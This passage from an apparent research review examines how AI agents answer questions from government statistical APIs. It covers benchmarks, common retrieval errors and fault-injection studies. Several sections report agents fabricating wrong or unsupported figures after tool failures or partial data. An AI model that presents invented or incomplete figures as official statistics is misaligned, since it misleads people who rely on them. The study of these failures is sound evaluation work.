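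Ma and colleagues found almost the reverse with their database questions. The agents rarely chose the wrong data source, and 85% of wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code. The two findings are compatible because Ma and colleagues gave the agents a description of every database, while CIVI's agents had the whole web to search. Whether retrieval or analysis is the main bottleneck depends on how much of the search the benchmark's designer has already done.

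### Including questions that the data cannot answer

A benchmark with only answerable questions rewards an agent for always producing a figure. LongDA has this limitation because all its questions come from published results.

Suppose an evaluator connects two agents to the PLACES server and asks each nine answerable questions and one invented to be unanswerable: "What percentage of children in Wayne County experienced food insecurity in 2022?" PLACES covers only adults. Agent A always gives a figure. It gets eight of the answerable questions right and one wrong, and it reports the adult rate of 19.4% as the rate for children. Agent B gets seven right, says that it could not find answers to the other two, and explains that the dataset has no figures for children.

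| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each correct figure | 8 | 7 |
| Also one point for correctly declining | 8 | 8 |
| Also minus one point for each wrong figure | 6 | 8 |

When only correct figures count, neither agent scores on the question about children, and Agent A wins. If a correct refusal also earns credit, the agents tie. Agent B moves ahead when wrong figures also lose points, which makes sense if a user is more likely to be harmed by a false statistic than by a missing one. The size of the penalty reflects a judgement about that harm. An agent that declined every question would score 0, 1 and 1 under the three rules, so it could not win by being too cautious.

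Siebenmann and colleagues included 30 unanswerable questions among their 199 and report that GPT-4.1 rejected them almost perfectly. Their measure, taken in the search test, is the share of all questions that the system correctly classifies as answerable or unanswerable. An agent that never rejected a question would still score 85%, because 169 of the questions are answerable. The share of unanswerable questions rejected would be easier to interpret.

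Wu and colleagues go further and require a good reason for declining. In 24 of their 400 tasks, the agent must identify what is missing and offer the most detailed alternative that the data support. Another 254 tasks require a qualified answer. In one, the agent must calculate how the number of water and sewer requests changed in San Francisco's districts between 2024 and 2025, without claiming to know why. Allowing qualified answers and alternatives is closer to good statistical practice than making the agent choose between answering and refusing.

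The wording of these CivicBench tasks has a serious weakness. Wu and colleagues found that it was enough on its own to predict perfectly whether a question called for a direct answer, a qualified answer or a refusal. The agent still has to find the evidence to get full credit, but a model could learn when to refuse without checking the data, by relying on clues in the phrasing that real users do not give.

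### How benchmark tools compare with real ones

Benchmark designers normally choose tools that work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined what this selection leaves out. The official registry, a public list of MCP servers, had 24,135 entries on August 22, 2026. Afsar randomly drew 400 of the 7,258 active servers that users install from npm, a package library, and run on their own computers. He tried to start each server once, without repairs or login credentials.

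| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and responded | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or respond | 150 | 37.5% |
| Required credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, 16 (66.7%) started. This set is so small that the size of the gap between it and the larger sample is very uncertain, but the finding that more than a third of listed servers did not start is based on the larger sample. Some of those servers might have worked on a second attempt. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious error in the formal description of its parameters. Agents that choose a server from the registry are therefore more likely to encounter one that doesn't run than one with a malformed tool description.

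Afsar then compared the working servers' tool descriptions with those in BFCL and UltraTool, another tool-use benchmark. Exact repeats made up 68.8% of BFCL's tool records and 85.6% of UltraTool's, compared with 0.4% for the real servers. A model tested on either benchmark therefore faces far fewer distinct tools than there are tool records. This does not make the results wrong, because a benchmark may have good reason to use the same tool in many tasks.

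After exact repeats were removed, 16.7% of the tools in BFCL still closely resembled another tool, nearly always one in a different task. Among tools from real servers, the share was 2.8%, and the similar tools were always on the same server. UltraTool had almost none, so this is not a general flaw of artificial benchmarks. An agent connected to a real server may have to choose between several similar tools, such as one that lists records and one that fetches a single record. BFCL had an average of 1.8 tools per task, while the real servers averaged 14.2 each, so a good BFCL score is weak evidence that a model will choose well on a large server.

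The study provides little evidence about government servers. Locally run npm servers were only 30.7% of the registry in August, and their share was falling as the number of hosted servers grew. Google's hosted Data Commons server, for example, was outside the sample. Afsar also left out BFCL's multi-turn tasks, whose tools are in separate files.

### Benchmarks built on public data

Six recent benchmarks use public data or official information, but none scores an agent's query to an agency's API. BFCL and MCP-Bench score tool calls, though not mainly calls to statistical agencies. Despite its flaws, the GSA pilot tested the combination of official data and API calls that the larger benchmarks miss.

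CIVI's agents browse the web. Those in OGD4All search a catalogue of Zurich's datasets and then analyse the files. The PublicAgent system (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) clarifies the user's question, searches open-data repositories, runs code on a dataset and writes a report. CivicBench, LongDA and DataGovBench give the agent the files at the start. DataGovBench, from *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026), draws on 53 English-language data portals. An unrelated benchmark, also called *DataGovBench* (2025), tests data cleaning and integration.

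| Benchmark | Source | Size and task | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD4All | Siebenmann and colleagues | 199 questions on Zurich data, 30 unanswerable | Search measures; GPT-4o judges the answers | GPT-4.1: 98.2% with the right data supplied |
| PublicAgent | Montazeri and colleagues | 50 queries, each needing a report | Four grades from 1 to 10 | No accuracy rate, only comparisons between versions |
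| CIVI | Liu and colleagues | 4,097 multiple-choice questions on public services | Exact set of correct options | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.3% |
| CivicBench | Wu and colleagues | 400 analyses of records from four US cities | Values, sources, scope and justified refusals | GPT-5.6-terra: 0.558 out of 1 |
| DataGovBench | Hasegawa and colleagues | 211 question sets on large tables; insight reports on six datasets | Exact match for text; four models judge charts | "Low accuracy" even for the top models |
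| LongDA | Li and colleagues | 505 queries on 17 US surveys | Within 5% or one unit | GPT-5: 69.2% |

The scores cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks, models and dates differ. The 98.2% for OGD4All comes from 2025, when GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1. Siebenmann and colleagues acknowledge that the best models have saturated the benchmark, so it can no longer distinguish between them. They wrote each question to have a single clear answer. The high score is good evidence that models can handle short, precise analyses of supplied data, but it doesn't show how they would handle a vague question from a resident.

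The low results for DataGovBench partly reflect how the team chose its questions. Four language models proposed questions and wrote code to answer them, and the team discarded as too easy any question on which all four models agreed. This removed only about 6% of the questions, but the remaining questions still lean towards ones that models find hard. The tables are also large, averaging 210,000 rows. More than half of the question sets contain several sub-questions, and the stricter of two scores requires all of them to be right. An agent that answers each sub-question correctly 80% of the time would pass only 51% of sets with three independent sub-questions.

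GPT-5.6-terra achieved the best CivicBench score, 0.558, with a memory system that Wu and colleagues designed. It scored 0.541 without the system, a difference small enough to be chance. It completed every task but got none entirely right, so its score consists wholly of partial credit. Some other models scored low largely because unfinished tasks counted as zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 38% of the tasks without the memory system. Its score of 0.097 therefore reflects both poor analysis and failure to return a usable answer within the limit of eight steps.

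LongDA is the closest of the six to a government statistician's work. The agent has to search documentation that averages 263,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), find the right variables and survey weights, and calculate the result. GPT-5 gave an answer in the required format for 91% of queries and a correct one for 69%, so most of its errors were wrong numbers rather than missing ones, even with the generous tolerance.

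CIVI's questions cover topics such as eligibility, deadlines and fees rather than statistics, but the benchmark is useful here because it compares agents with people. On the same 150 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% and people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%, though only five people took part. All ten models together averaged 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones. The multiple-choice format makes the task easier in one respect, because the agent picks from eight options that include the correct answer, while an assistant reporting a statistic has to produce the number itself.

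PublicAgent provides the least evidence about whether figures are correct. Montazeri and colleagues average the grades for factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence, so a report that scored 4 for consistency and 9 for the other three would still average 7.75 out of 10. Their main result, a win rate of 97.5% for specialised agents with the strongest model, suggests that dividing the work among agents helps, but it does not show how often the reports were right.

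### The Commerce Department's evaluation tool

The US Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have planned an evaluation that would let agencies test their own data as well as language models. America's DataHub, a public-private consortium that runs research for NSF's statistical centre, issued the request for proposals, *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* (2025). The request asked for a collection of questions and expert answers on Commerce statistics, and for an open-source tool to run them on the models. An agency could improve a dataset's documentation, then repeat the questions to see whether the answers got better. The pilot was to include both older and newer datasets, in case older publication standards cause more errors.

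The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago won the contract. Dominique Duval-Diop, the Commerce Department's acting chief data officer, described the project at a January 2026 event, which the National Institute of Statistical Sciences summarised in *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026). The plan was to offer the tool to agencies through the National Secure Data Service, a shared federal service still in development.

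The most recent account is an undated project update from America's DataHub, which must be from 2026 because it mentions GPT-5.4. By then, NORC had a working version of the tool and had asked subject experts to test it. The experts were unfamiliar with it and had a lot to assess, so NORC prepared a workspace with 25 questions and answers, linked datasets and completed runs. The models were Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, each tested with and without added context. As described, the models don't query an API in either condition, so the tool would measure how well they know and interpret federal statistics more than how well they retrieve them.

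NORC's experience also raises doubts about exact answer keys. The update says several valid methods can lead to a correct answer, and it recommends judging whether the reasoning is sound and the source authoritative instead of requiring one standard response. It also warns that AI systems often miss footnotes, release notes and revision documents unless a user asks about them. There was no sign of a public release, a final report or accuracy results by early October 2026.

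## How does an agent get a wrong figure from a working API?

Even when an API returns valid official data, an agent can report a wrong figure because it requested the wrong data or misread the reply. The answer keys that Mendoza and colleagues wrote for the GSA pilot show how much one wrong choice can matter. Every wrong figure in this table is a real estimate from CDC PLACES, and only the last is likely to surprise a user.

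| Figure requested, for 2022 | Right answer | Wrong choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without health insurance in Nassau, New York | 5.8% | 2020 data | 11.7% |
| People who received food stamps in West Lafayette, Indiana | 13.8% | West Lafayette, Ohio | 21.3% |
| Adults lacking social support in West Lafayette, Indiana (raw rate) | 26.5% | Age-adjusted rate | 22.3% |
| Adults with health insurance in Davidson County, North Carolina | About 87% | Share without insurance | 13% |

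### The wrong series

An agent first has to choose a dataset and a series within it, and the codes can be very similar. In the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's continuing household survey, B19013_001E is median household income and B19113_001E is median family income. A query with either code succeeds, but the family figure leaves out people who live alone.

Sometimes the user names the wrong dataset. Webb (2026), in *Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data*, tested an AI agent with questions such as a request for decennial census data on income in Ohio. In 2005, the American Community Survey (ACS) replaced the part of the census that covered income. An agent could retrieve a correct ACS figure and wrongly attribute it to the census, or it could tell the user that they named the wrong dataset.

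An agent querying USAspending can easily mistake obligations, the money agencies have promised, for money already paid out. In the GSA answer key, the two differ most at the health and defence departments, by hundreds of billions of dollars over three years.

### The wrong year

Most measures in CDC's 2024 PLACES release describe 2022, because the ACS data that CDC needs for the estimates arrive about a year after the health survey results, and CDC then has to run its statistical model.

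Suppose a user asks for the share of adults without health insurance in Nassau in 2022. The agent opens the 2022 release, which contains 2020 data because of a two-year lag, and reports 11.7%, about twice the right rate. If it had also filtered the rows by the year 2022, it would have received an empty table and might have noticed the problem. Without that filter, the only sign of the error is the year in the row.

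Mendoza and colleagues saw this confusion in chatbots without a data connection, so their results don't show how often it happens to agents that query the API. With the team's MCP server, Claude used the right year in every trial. The server's tool takes the year of the data as a parameter and builds the query itself, so the model probably didn't have to choose a release.

The documentation makes this mistake easy to make. The 2023 release uses 2021 data for 29 measures, according to a note on the third-party platform that hosts the API documentation. The team did not find this on CDC's methodology page or in its FAQ, and the note does not say that other releases have the same lag. CDC carried five measures in the 2025 release over from the 2022 survey, so an agent should check the year in each row rather than subtract two from the release year.

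An ACS estimate labeled with a single year can cover several. The five-year estimate for 2024, for example, averages data from 2020 to 2024. The *Open Census MCP Server*, an independent project that Webb used for his test, returns five-year estimates unless the agent asks for one-year ones. This default is sensible because the Census Bureau publishes standard one-year estimates only for areas with at least 65,000 people. But if an agent compares the 2023 and 2024 five-year estimates to measure a one-year change, the two figures share four years of data.

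Very recent data may also be incomplete. USAspending holds back defence awards for 90 days, according to the GSA answer key, so even a correct query for the latest quarter would return a total that is too low.

### The wrong place or form of the measure

Place names cause errors even when the user thinks the question is clear. The GSA question about Nassau is ambiguous because New York has a Nassau County on Long Island and a village of Nassau near Albany. Webb's questions include the population of "Washington" and the number of poor families in "Springfield". An agent that picks one of the possible places without saying so may report a correct figure for a place the user did not mean.

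An agent can also query the wrong geographic level. New York County covers only Manhattan, so an agent that uses it for New York City leaves out the other four boroughs. Alexandria, Virginia, is an independent city that belongs to no county, so a search for its figures inside a neighbouring county will fail or return data for the wrong area.

The agent then has to choose the right form of the measure, raw or age-adjusted. In Wayne County, the two food insecurity rates differ by less than one percentage point, but in West Lafayette, a university town with many young adults, the two rates for lack of social support differ by more than four points.

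An agent can also compare income figures incorrectly. The Census Bureau adjusts five-year income estimates for inflation, but only to the last year of each period. An agent that compares Philadelphia's 2010 and 2022 estimates must still convert them to the same year's dollars. The label "inflation-adjusted" could easily lead it to skip this step.

### Missing filters, partial tables and wrong units

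One GSA question is how much the Department of Health and Human Services awarded to non-profit organisations in Texas in fiscal year 2022. Getting the answer, $3.2 billion, requires filtering by department, recipient type, state and year. If the agent leaves out the recipient type, the API correctly adds up the department's awards to all recipients in Texas. Filtering by calendar year 2022 would also return twelve months of real data, but fiscal year 2022 began in October 2021.

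An unnecessary filter can be just as harmful. USAspending records negative amounts when an agency reduces an earlier commitment. An agent that filters them out as apparent errors would overstate the total.

An agent may also mistake the first page of a large table for the whole table, as with the 1,000-row limit on PLACES. In this case the API returns what the agent requested, unlike when a fault cuts a response short. The effect on the answer depends on the question and the order of the rows. If the API lists recipients from largest to smallest, the first page is enough to identify the largest one, but a total calculated from that page will be too low and an average will be too high.

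An agent can retrieve the right data and still misreport it by mishandling units. PLACES publishes the share of adults without health insurance, so a model asked what share have insurance must subtract the figure from 100%. The GSA team asked for the difference in insurance coverage between two counties, and its answer key gives 13% minus 4.9% as "7.9%". The answer should be in percentage points, and the difference between the printed figures is 8.1. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, but a strict grader could mark 8.1 wrong.

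### Leaving out the margin of error

An agent can make every choice correctly and still mislead the user by presenting a very uncertain estimate as exact. The ACS publishes a margin of error for each estimate at 90% confidence. Statisticians use it to calculate the standard error and the coefficient of variation, which shows how large the error is relative to the estimate:

```
standard error = margin of error / 1.645
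coefficient of variation = standard error / estimate × 100%
```

Suppose a county's estimated poverty rate is 12%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The standard error is about 5.5 points and the coefficient of variation is about 46%. Webb's guidance treats estimates with a coefficient of variation above 40% as unreliable for most purposes, though it notes that not every statistician uses this threshold. A user who sees only "12%" could not tell that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

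Margins of error also matter in comparisons, but agents and evaluators can apply them too crudely. If one county has a rate of 20% and another 25%, each with a margin of 3 points, their ranges overlap. The difference is still statistically significant at the 90% level:

```
standard error of the difference = √(1.82² + 1.82²) ≈ 2.58
5 / 2.58 ≈ 1.94, which is greater than 1.645
```

The GSA answer key may still be right about diabetes in Brooks and Cameron counties, since it describes Cameron's rate as only slightly higher. But overlapping intervals alone don't prove that the two rates are similar.

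### Mathematica's test on survey records

The research organisation Mathematica tested whether models could produce correct statistics from individual survey records. Dotter and Shao (2026) describe the method in *Trusting your LLM*, and Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) summarise the results in a post with the same title. The 35 tasks used the public ACS microdata, which contain anonymised answers from a sample of people and households. Some tasks required population estimates and others required estimates of cause and effect. Mathematica compared the models' results with answers it had already validated.

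An agent that calculates a figure from individual survey records can get it wrong by ignoring the weights, a mistake that a finished table usually prevents. Each record's weight is roughly the number of people it represents. Suppose a sample contains one poor person with a weight of 50 and two people who are not poor, with weights of 100 and 150. Code that ignores the weights runs without an error message and gives a poverty rate of one in three, or 33%. The weighted rate is 50 out of 300, or 17%.

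Mathematica ran the tasks under two conditions. In the first, the models had no access to the data and could not run code, so they unsurprisingly made large errors. This condition was mainly useful for checking whether the models had already seen the answers in training. In the second, they could analyse the data with code.

The models still made errors when they had the data, and their accuracy on the descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. If each model attempted each task once, these percentages are consistent with either 12 or 24 tasks, so the best and worst models may have been only two or four correct answers apart. Accuracy varied more between models on the cause-and-effect tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got all of those right but made errors on population estimates.

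The test showed that a model can have valid official data and working code and still calculate the wrong figure. It did not involve an API, so it did not measure errors in choosing an endpoint or handling paginated results.

### Does guidance on using the data help?

Webb tested whether short pieces of expert advice could improve an agent's answers about Census data. He presented the work at a federal statistics event in April 2026 and states in his slides, *Building with MCP, Agentic Systems, and Open Data* (2026), that the opinions are his own, not the Census Bureau's.

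Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 39 questions under three conditions, with the same two tools for finding and retrieving Census data in each. In the first condition, it had no other help. In the second, software searched 354 pages of Census documentation and added the five most relevant excerpts to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the third, Claude had to call a guidance tool that returned relevant items from a set of 36 short statements, such as one explaining when a large coefficient of variation makes an estimate unreliable. An expert had selected nearly all of the statements from material that software had extracted from the same documentation.

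Fifteen questions were routine, such as what the median rent is in Denver County. The other 24 involved difficulties such as small populations, ambiguous places or comparisons over time. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged the answers on five criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. According to the *CQS Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), a description of the project's method, the judges saw pairs of answers without knowing which condition produced each answer, and each judge scored every pair six times.

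| Guidance | Mean score out of 2 | Claims matched to tool output | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 78.3% of 253 | 2.8 cents |
| Document excerpts | 1.144 | 74.6% of 355 | 8.2 cents |
| Curated statements | 1.528 | 91.2% of 353 | 11.3 cents |

In the published paper, *Pragmatics* (2026), Webb reports the improvement over no guidance as a Cohen's d of 1.440, which is the average difference divided by how much the difference varies between questions. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. The improvement over document excerpts was 0.922. The effect was strongest for communicating uncertainty, at 1.353 compared with no guidance.

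These scores do not show that the guidance made wrong figures less common. Among claims that the automated check could fully verify, 99.7% were correct with curated statements (about one contradicted the tool output), 98.9% with excerpts (about three) and 100% without guidance (none). Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from claims that the check could not verify. Claude nearly always reported the tools' figures accurately, and the guidance mainly improved what it said about them. The check also could not detect when Claude correctly copied a figure for the wrong place or year.

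Webb expected the guidance to help most with difficult questions, but the effect was larger on routine ones (Cohen's d of 2.347 against 1.135). He takes this as evidence that the statements are useful beyond the special cases. Part of the reason may be that routine questions resemble one another, so a consistent improvement produces a high Cohen's d even if it is not much larger than the improvement on difficult questions. The judges also rewarded answers that gave margins of error and precise sources, which an answer about a large county can add without changing its main figure.

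The comparison between the two kinds of guidance supports a weaker conclusion than Webb suggests. Claude had to consult the curated statements before doing anything else, but had to use the document excerpts only "where applicable". This difference may partly explain the better results with the curated statements. A single expert selected the statements, only one model answered the questions, and no human experts graded the answers. The results and the scoring rubric in Webb's draft also use different names for four of the five criteria, so the effects on those criteria are hard to interpret.

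### What server design can do

Mendoza and colleagues give detailed advice on preventing query errors, based on building two servers and talking to the people who run the APIs rather than on comparing different designs.

The team recommends using a small number of tools, each of which handles several related API calls and has a clear name, examples and hints about when to use it. In hindsight, the team would have grouped the USAspending calls more like the menus on the website, so that Claude needed fewer calls per question.

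They also recommend giving each parameter a type and, where possible, a list of allowed values. For PLACES, part of such a definition might look like this (an illustration, not the team's code):

```json
{
  "data_year": {
    "type": "integer",
    "enum": [2018, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022],
    "description": "Year of data collection, not year of release"
  },
  "rate_type": {
    "type": "string",
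    "enum": ["crude", "age_adjusted"]
  }
}
```

If the server requires both the form of the measure and the year as parameters, the model must choose a form, and the server can find the release that contains that year. But checking against a list of allowed values won't catch a valid value that is wrong for the question. For example, the server would accept the Census code for Minnesota (27) when the question is about Michigan (26).

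For large tables, the GSA team suggests that the server fetch all the pages when the model is unlikely to do so. It also advises limiting the size of responses, because Claude Desktop appeared to cap tool results at about 1 MB. These suggestions can conflict. At 500 bytes per row, the roughly 6,600 rows of PLACES data for Michigan's counties would be 3.3 MB. The server can avoid the conflict by doing the filtering or calculation itself and returning only the result. Claude answered all three regional questions correctly with the team's comparison tools, but the team did not test the server without them, so it is unknown how much the tools helped.

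Nigenda and colleagues report that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation made all the models perform worse, though they do not say by how much. Webb found that adding text to descriptions can also cause problems. He had a language model add context to 2,500 descriptions of Census variables, then compared them using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can search by similarity. With one embedding model, the average similarity between descriptions rose from 0.43 to 0.63, and the ability to separate different groups of variables fell by 64%. That ability fell by 87% with a larger model.

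The added text used the same statistical vocabulary for every variable, which made the variables harder to tell apart. If a server uses similarity search to find variables, this is a good reason to write descriptions that emphasise differences, such as household income versus family income, instead of adding general background. The experiment concerns only similarity search, so it does not show that longer tool descriptions would confuse a language model.

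## Can an agent still find the right figure after a call fails?

The GSA pilot offers little evidence on how agents handle failed calls, because only one USAspending endpoint happened to be down during its tests. Researchers who study these failures usually cause them deliberately, choosing when and how they occur, a method called fault injection.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a testbed for this purpose. The testbed does not use government data, so its results describe tool failure in general.

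### How RetryRealistic works

RetryRealistic gives an agent eight tools for reading and writing files, querying databases, requesting data from a web server, running a limited set of commands and doing arithmetic. The files and databases are real, and the web server runs on the same machine and returns prepared data. When RetryRealistic blocks access to a file, the operating system itself refuses to open it, so the agent gets the same error it would get outside the test.

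Each of the 30 tasks takes at least two to seven tool calls and has a known answer. For every task, the team chose one call as the target. The first time the agent makes that call, it meets one of nine faults. Three of them (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) clear with a probability of 50% on a retry. If retries are independent, an agent that tries three more times will get through in most cases:

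```
1 − 0.5³ = 0.875
```

The other six faults persist however often the agent repeats the call, so it has to either give up or use the alternative route that the team built into each task.

Four agents each attempted every task three times with each fault that applied to it, making 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total. A language model compared the final answers with the known ones and classified each run as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A run is correct if the agent gives the right result, even through a workaround, and fabricated if the agent states a wrong or unsupported value. It is an honest failure if the agent reports that the data are unavailable, states no result or gives no answer.

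The last two categories are broader than their names suggest. An agent counts as fabricating if it adds up the right numbers incorrectly, and as failing honestly if it runs out of steps without answering.

### Results by agent

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
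| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers at similar rates. When they didn't find the right answer, Haiku gave a wrong one about half the time, and DeepSeek about one time in six. DeepSeek would therefore be much safer for someone looking up an official statistic.

The team also ran every task without a fault but does not report the results. Llama 3.1 8B may have failed many of the tasks even when all the tools worked, so its 18.9% doesn't show how much the faults reduced its performance.

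### Results by fault

The second column of this table gives a rough equivalent of each fault on a government API.

| Fault | On a government API | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | First page of a longer table | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Garbled reply | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Restricted dataset | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
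| Timeout | Query that takes too long | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Endpoint briefly down | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Authentication required | Missing or expired key | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | Crash in the server's code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Dataset moved or withdrawn | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Service busy | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

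Partial data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but their calculation supports this only weakly. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from other things, such as the task and chance. Fabrication rates for every fault except partial data were between 6% and 16%, a narrower range than the one between the four agents. It is safer to conclude only that partial data are unusually likely to lead to fabrication.

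Agents that were denied access mostly failed honestly, probably in part because they had few other options. The operating system blocked the file for every tool, and the team had barred agents from changing the file's permissions. When the team lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers under this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. An agent querying an agency's API normally couldn't grant itself access to the data in this way.

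### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that, in runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call more often were less likely to fabricate. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7% of cases, while those that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

The team attributes this to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying the call or flagging the data, and bases its answer on it.

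The retry counts are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because a partial reply arrives marked as successful. The agent sees no failure to retry, so these runs automatically fall into the low-retry group. The team also counted how often agents repeated the targeted call after receiving partial or malformed data. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. When the fault was a denial of access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries. Retrying therefore doesn't seem to make an agent less likely to fabricate, and a high number of retries mostly shows that the agent could see the fault.

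A separate test gives much better evidence because it varied only what the targeted call returned: partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. The test used 27 tasks and kept the targeted call and the persistence of the fault the same.

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
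| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The content of the reply affected how often the models fabricated. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. The difference was small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%).

A clear denial hardly changed how often agents admitted failure, but it made them more likely to find the right answer by another route. This is a good reason for an MCP server to return an error when it has only part of the data, even if its developer cares more about correct answers than about honesty. The difference in results between a denial and an empty table is small enough to be chance, so the test doesn't show whether an explicit error is better than an empty table.

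### Removing the written reasoning

The agents normally write out their reasoning before each action, which researchers call a chain of thought. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so honest failures must have fallen from 37.1% to about 29%. Writing out the reasoning made the agents less likely to give a wrong figure when they had failed to find the right one, but it did not help them find the right one more often.

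Fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. The team suggests that an agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. This is plausible, but fabrication rose under every type of fault, including those with a clear error message. Writing out the reasoning probably also helps an agent decide how to respond to a failure it has already noticed.

### Do larger and newer models recover better?

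The RetryRealistic agents did not include the largest models. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. In one example, the user asks for Apple's share price in euros, so the agent has to look up the price and convert it.

The faults ToolMaze introduces are either error messages or replies that look normal but contain bad data, and both kinds can be temporary or permanent. ToolMaze deliberately makes the bad data obvious. For example, a tool might return Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's, or give a count of ten items but list only two.

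Without faults, Claude completed 77.0% of the tasks and Gemini 71.3%. The table shows their success rates with faults, first with a standard prompt and then with one that warned of tool failures and told the model to check whether the data made sense.

| Fault | Claude | Claude, warned | Gemini | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Permanent error | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
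| Temporary bad data | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Permanent bad data | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 70.0% of tasks when there were no faults and averaged 31.2% across the four faults, or 43.6% with the warning. So the problem RetryRealistic found with partial data is not limited to small models. RetryRealistic's rates are not comparable with ToolMaze's, partly because ToolMaze tasks are longer and an agent has to complete every step. ToolMaze also counts a task as a success if the agent correctly stops and reports a permanent fault that has no workaround.

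The warning helped a great deal, but even Gemini then succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks with bad data. Errors could be even harder to detect in official statistics. A model can reject a temperature of −50°C in a city as implausible, but the first 1,000 rows of a CDC table look plausible even when the rest are missing.

Larger models alone may not solve this. Across the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in the success rate without faults, but only 4.9 points in the rate of recovery from faults. Six models from several developers are weak evidence of a trend. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, between two sizes of the same model, gpt-oss. Faults in MCP tool calls, most of them permanent, cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The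 120-billion-parameter version kept no larger a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter version.

The larger version still completed 91.1% of the runs that had faults, so an evaluator who checked only whether the agent finished would have missed most of the damage the faults caused.

### When retrying helps

Retrying is often enough for temporary errors and has little downside when an agent only reads data, but software can retry automatically only if it can detect that the call failed. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the replies that agents received from real tools, then reran the agents with one reply altered. When they added automatic retries to the weakest of five agents, its success after timeouts rose from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever fix they tried.

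Models don't reliably retry failed calls on their own. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) randomly rejected an agent's tool calls with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3 while the agent filled gaps in a course timetable. Scores fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3. Because the rejections were random, repeating a call would usually have worked. Even at 0.3, only 2.7% of calls would fail three times in a row. The lower scores therefore suggest that the model often didn't repeat its calls or misunderstood the rejections. The test covered one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and one type of task. The paper shows the results only as heatmaps, so it gives no recovery rate.

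Part of the reason may be how the error reaches the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave open models the same error text in different parts of the conversation. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error instead appeared in a note attached to the user's message and the failed call was removed from the conversation, the same five models nearly always responded correctly.

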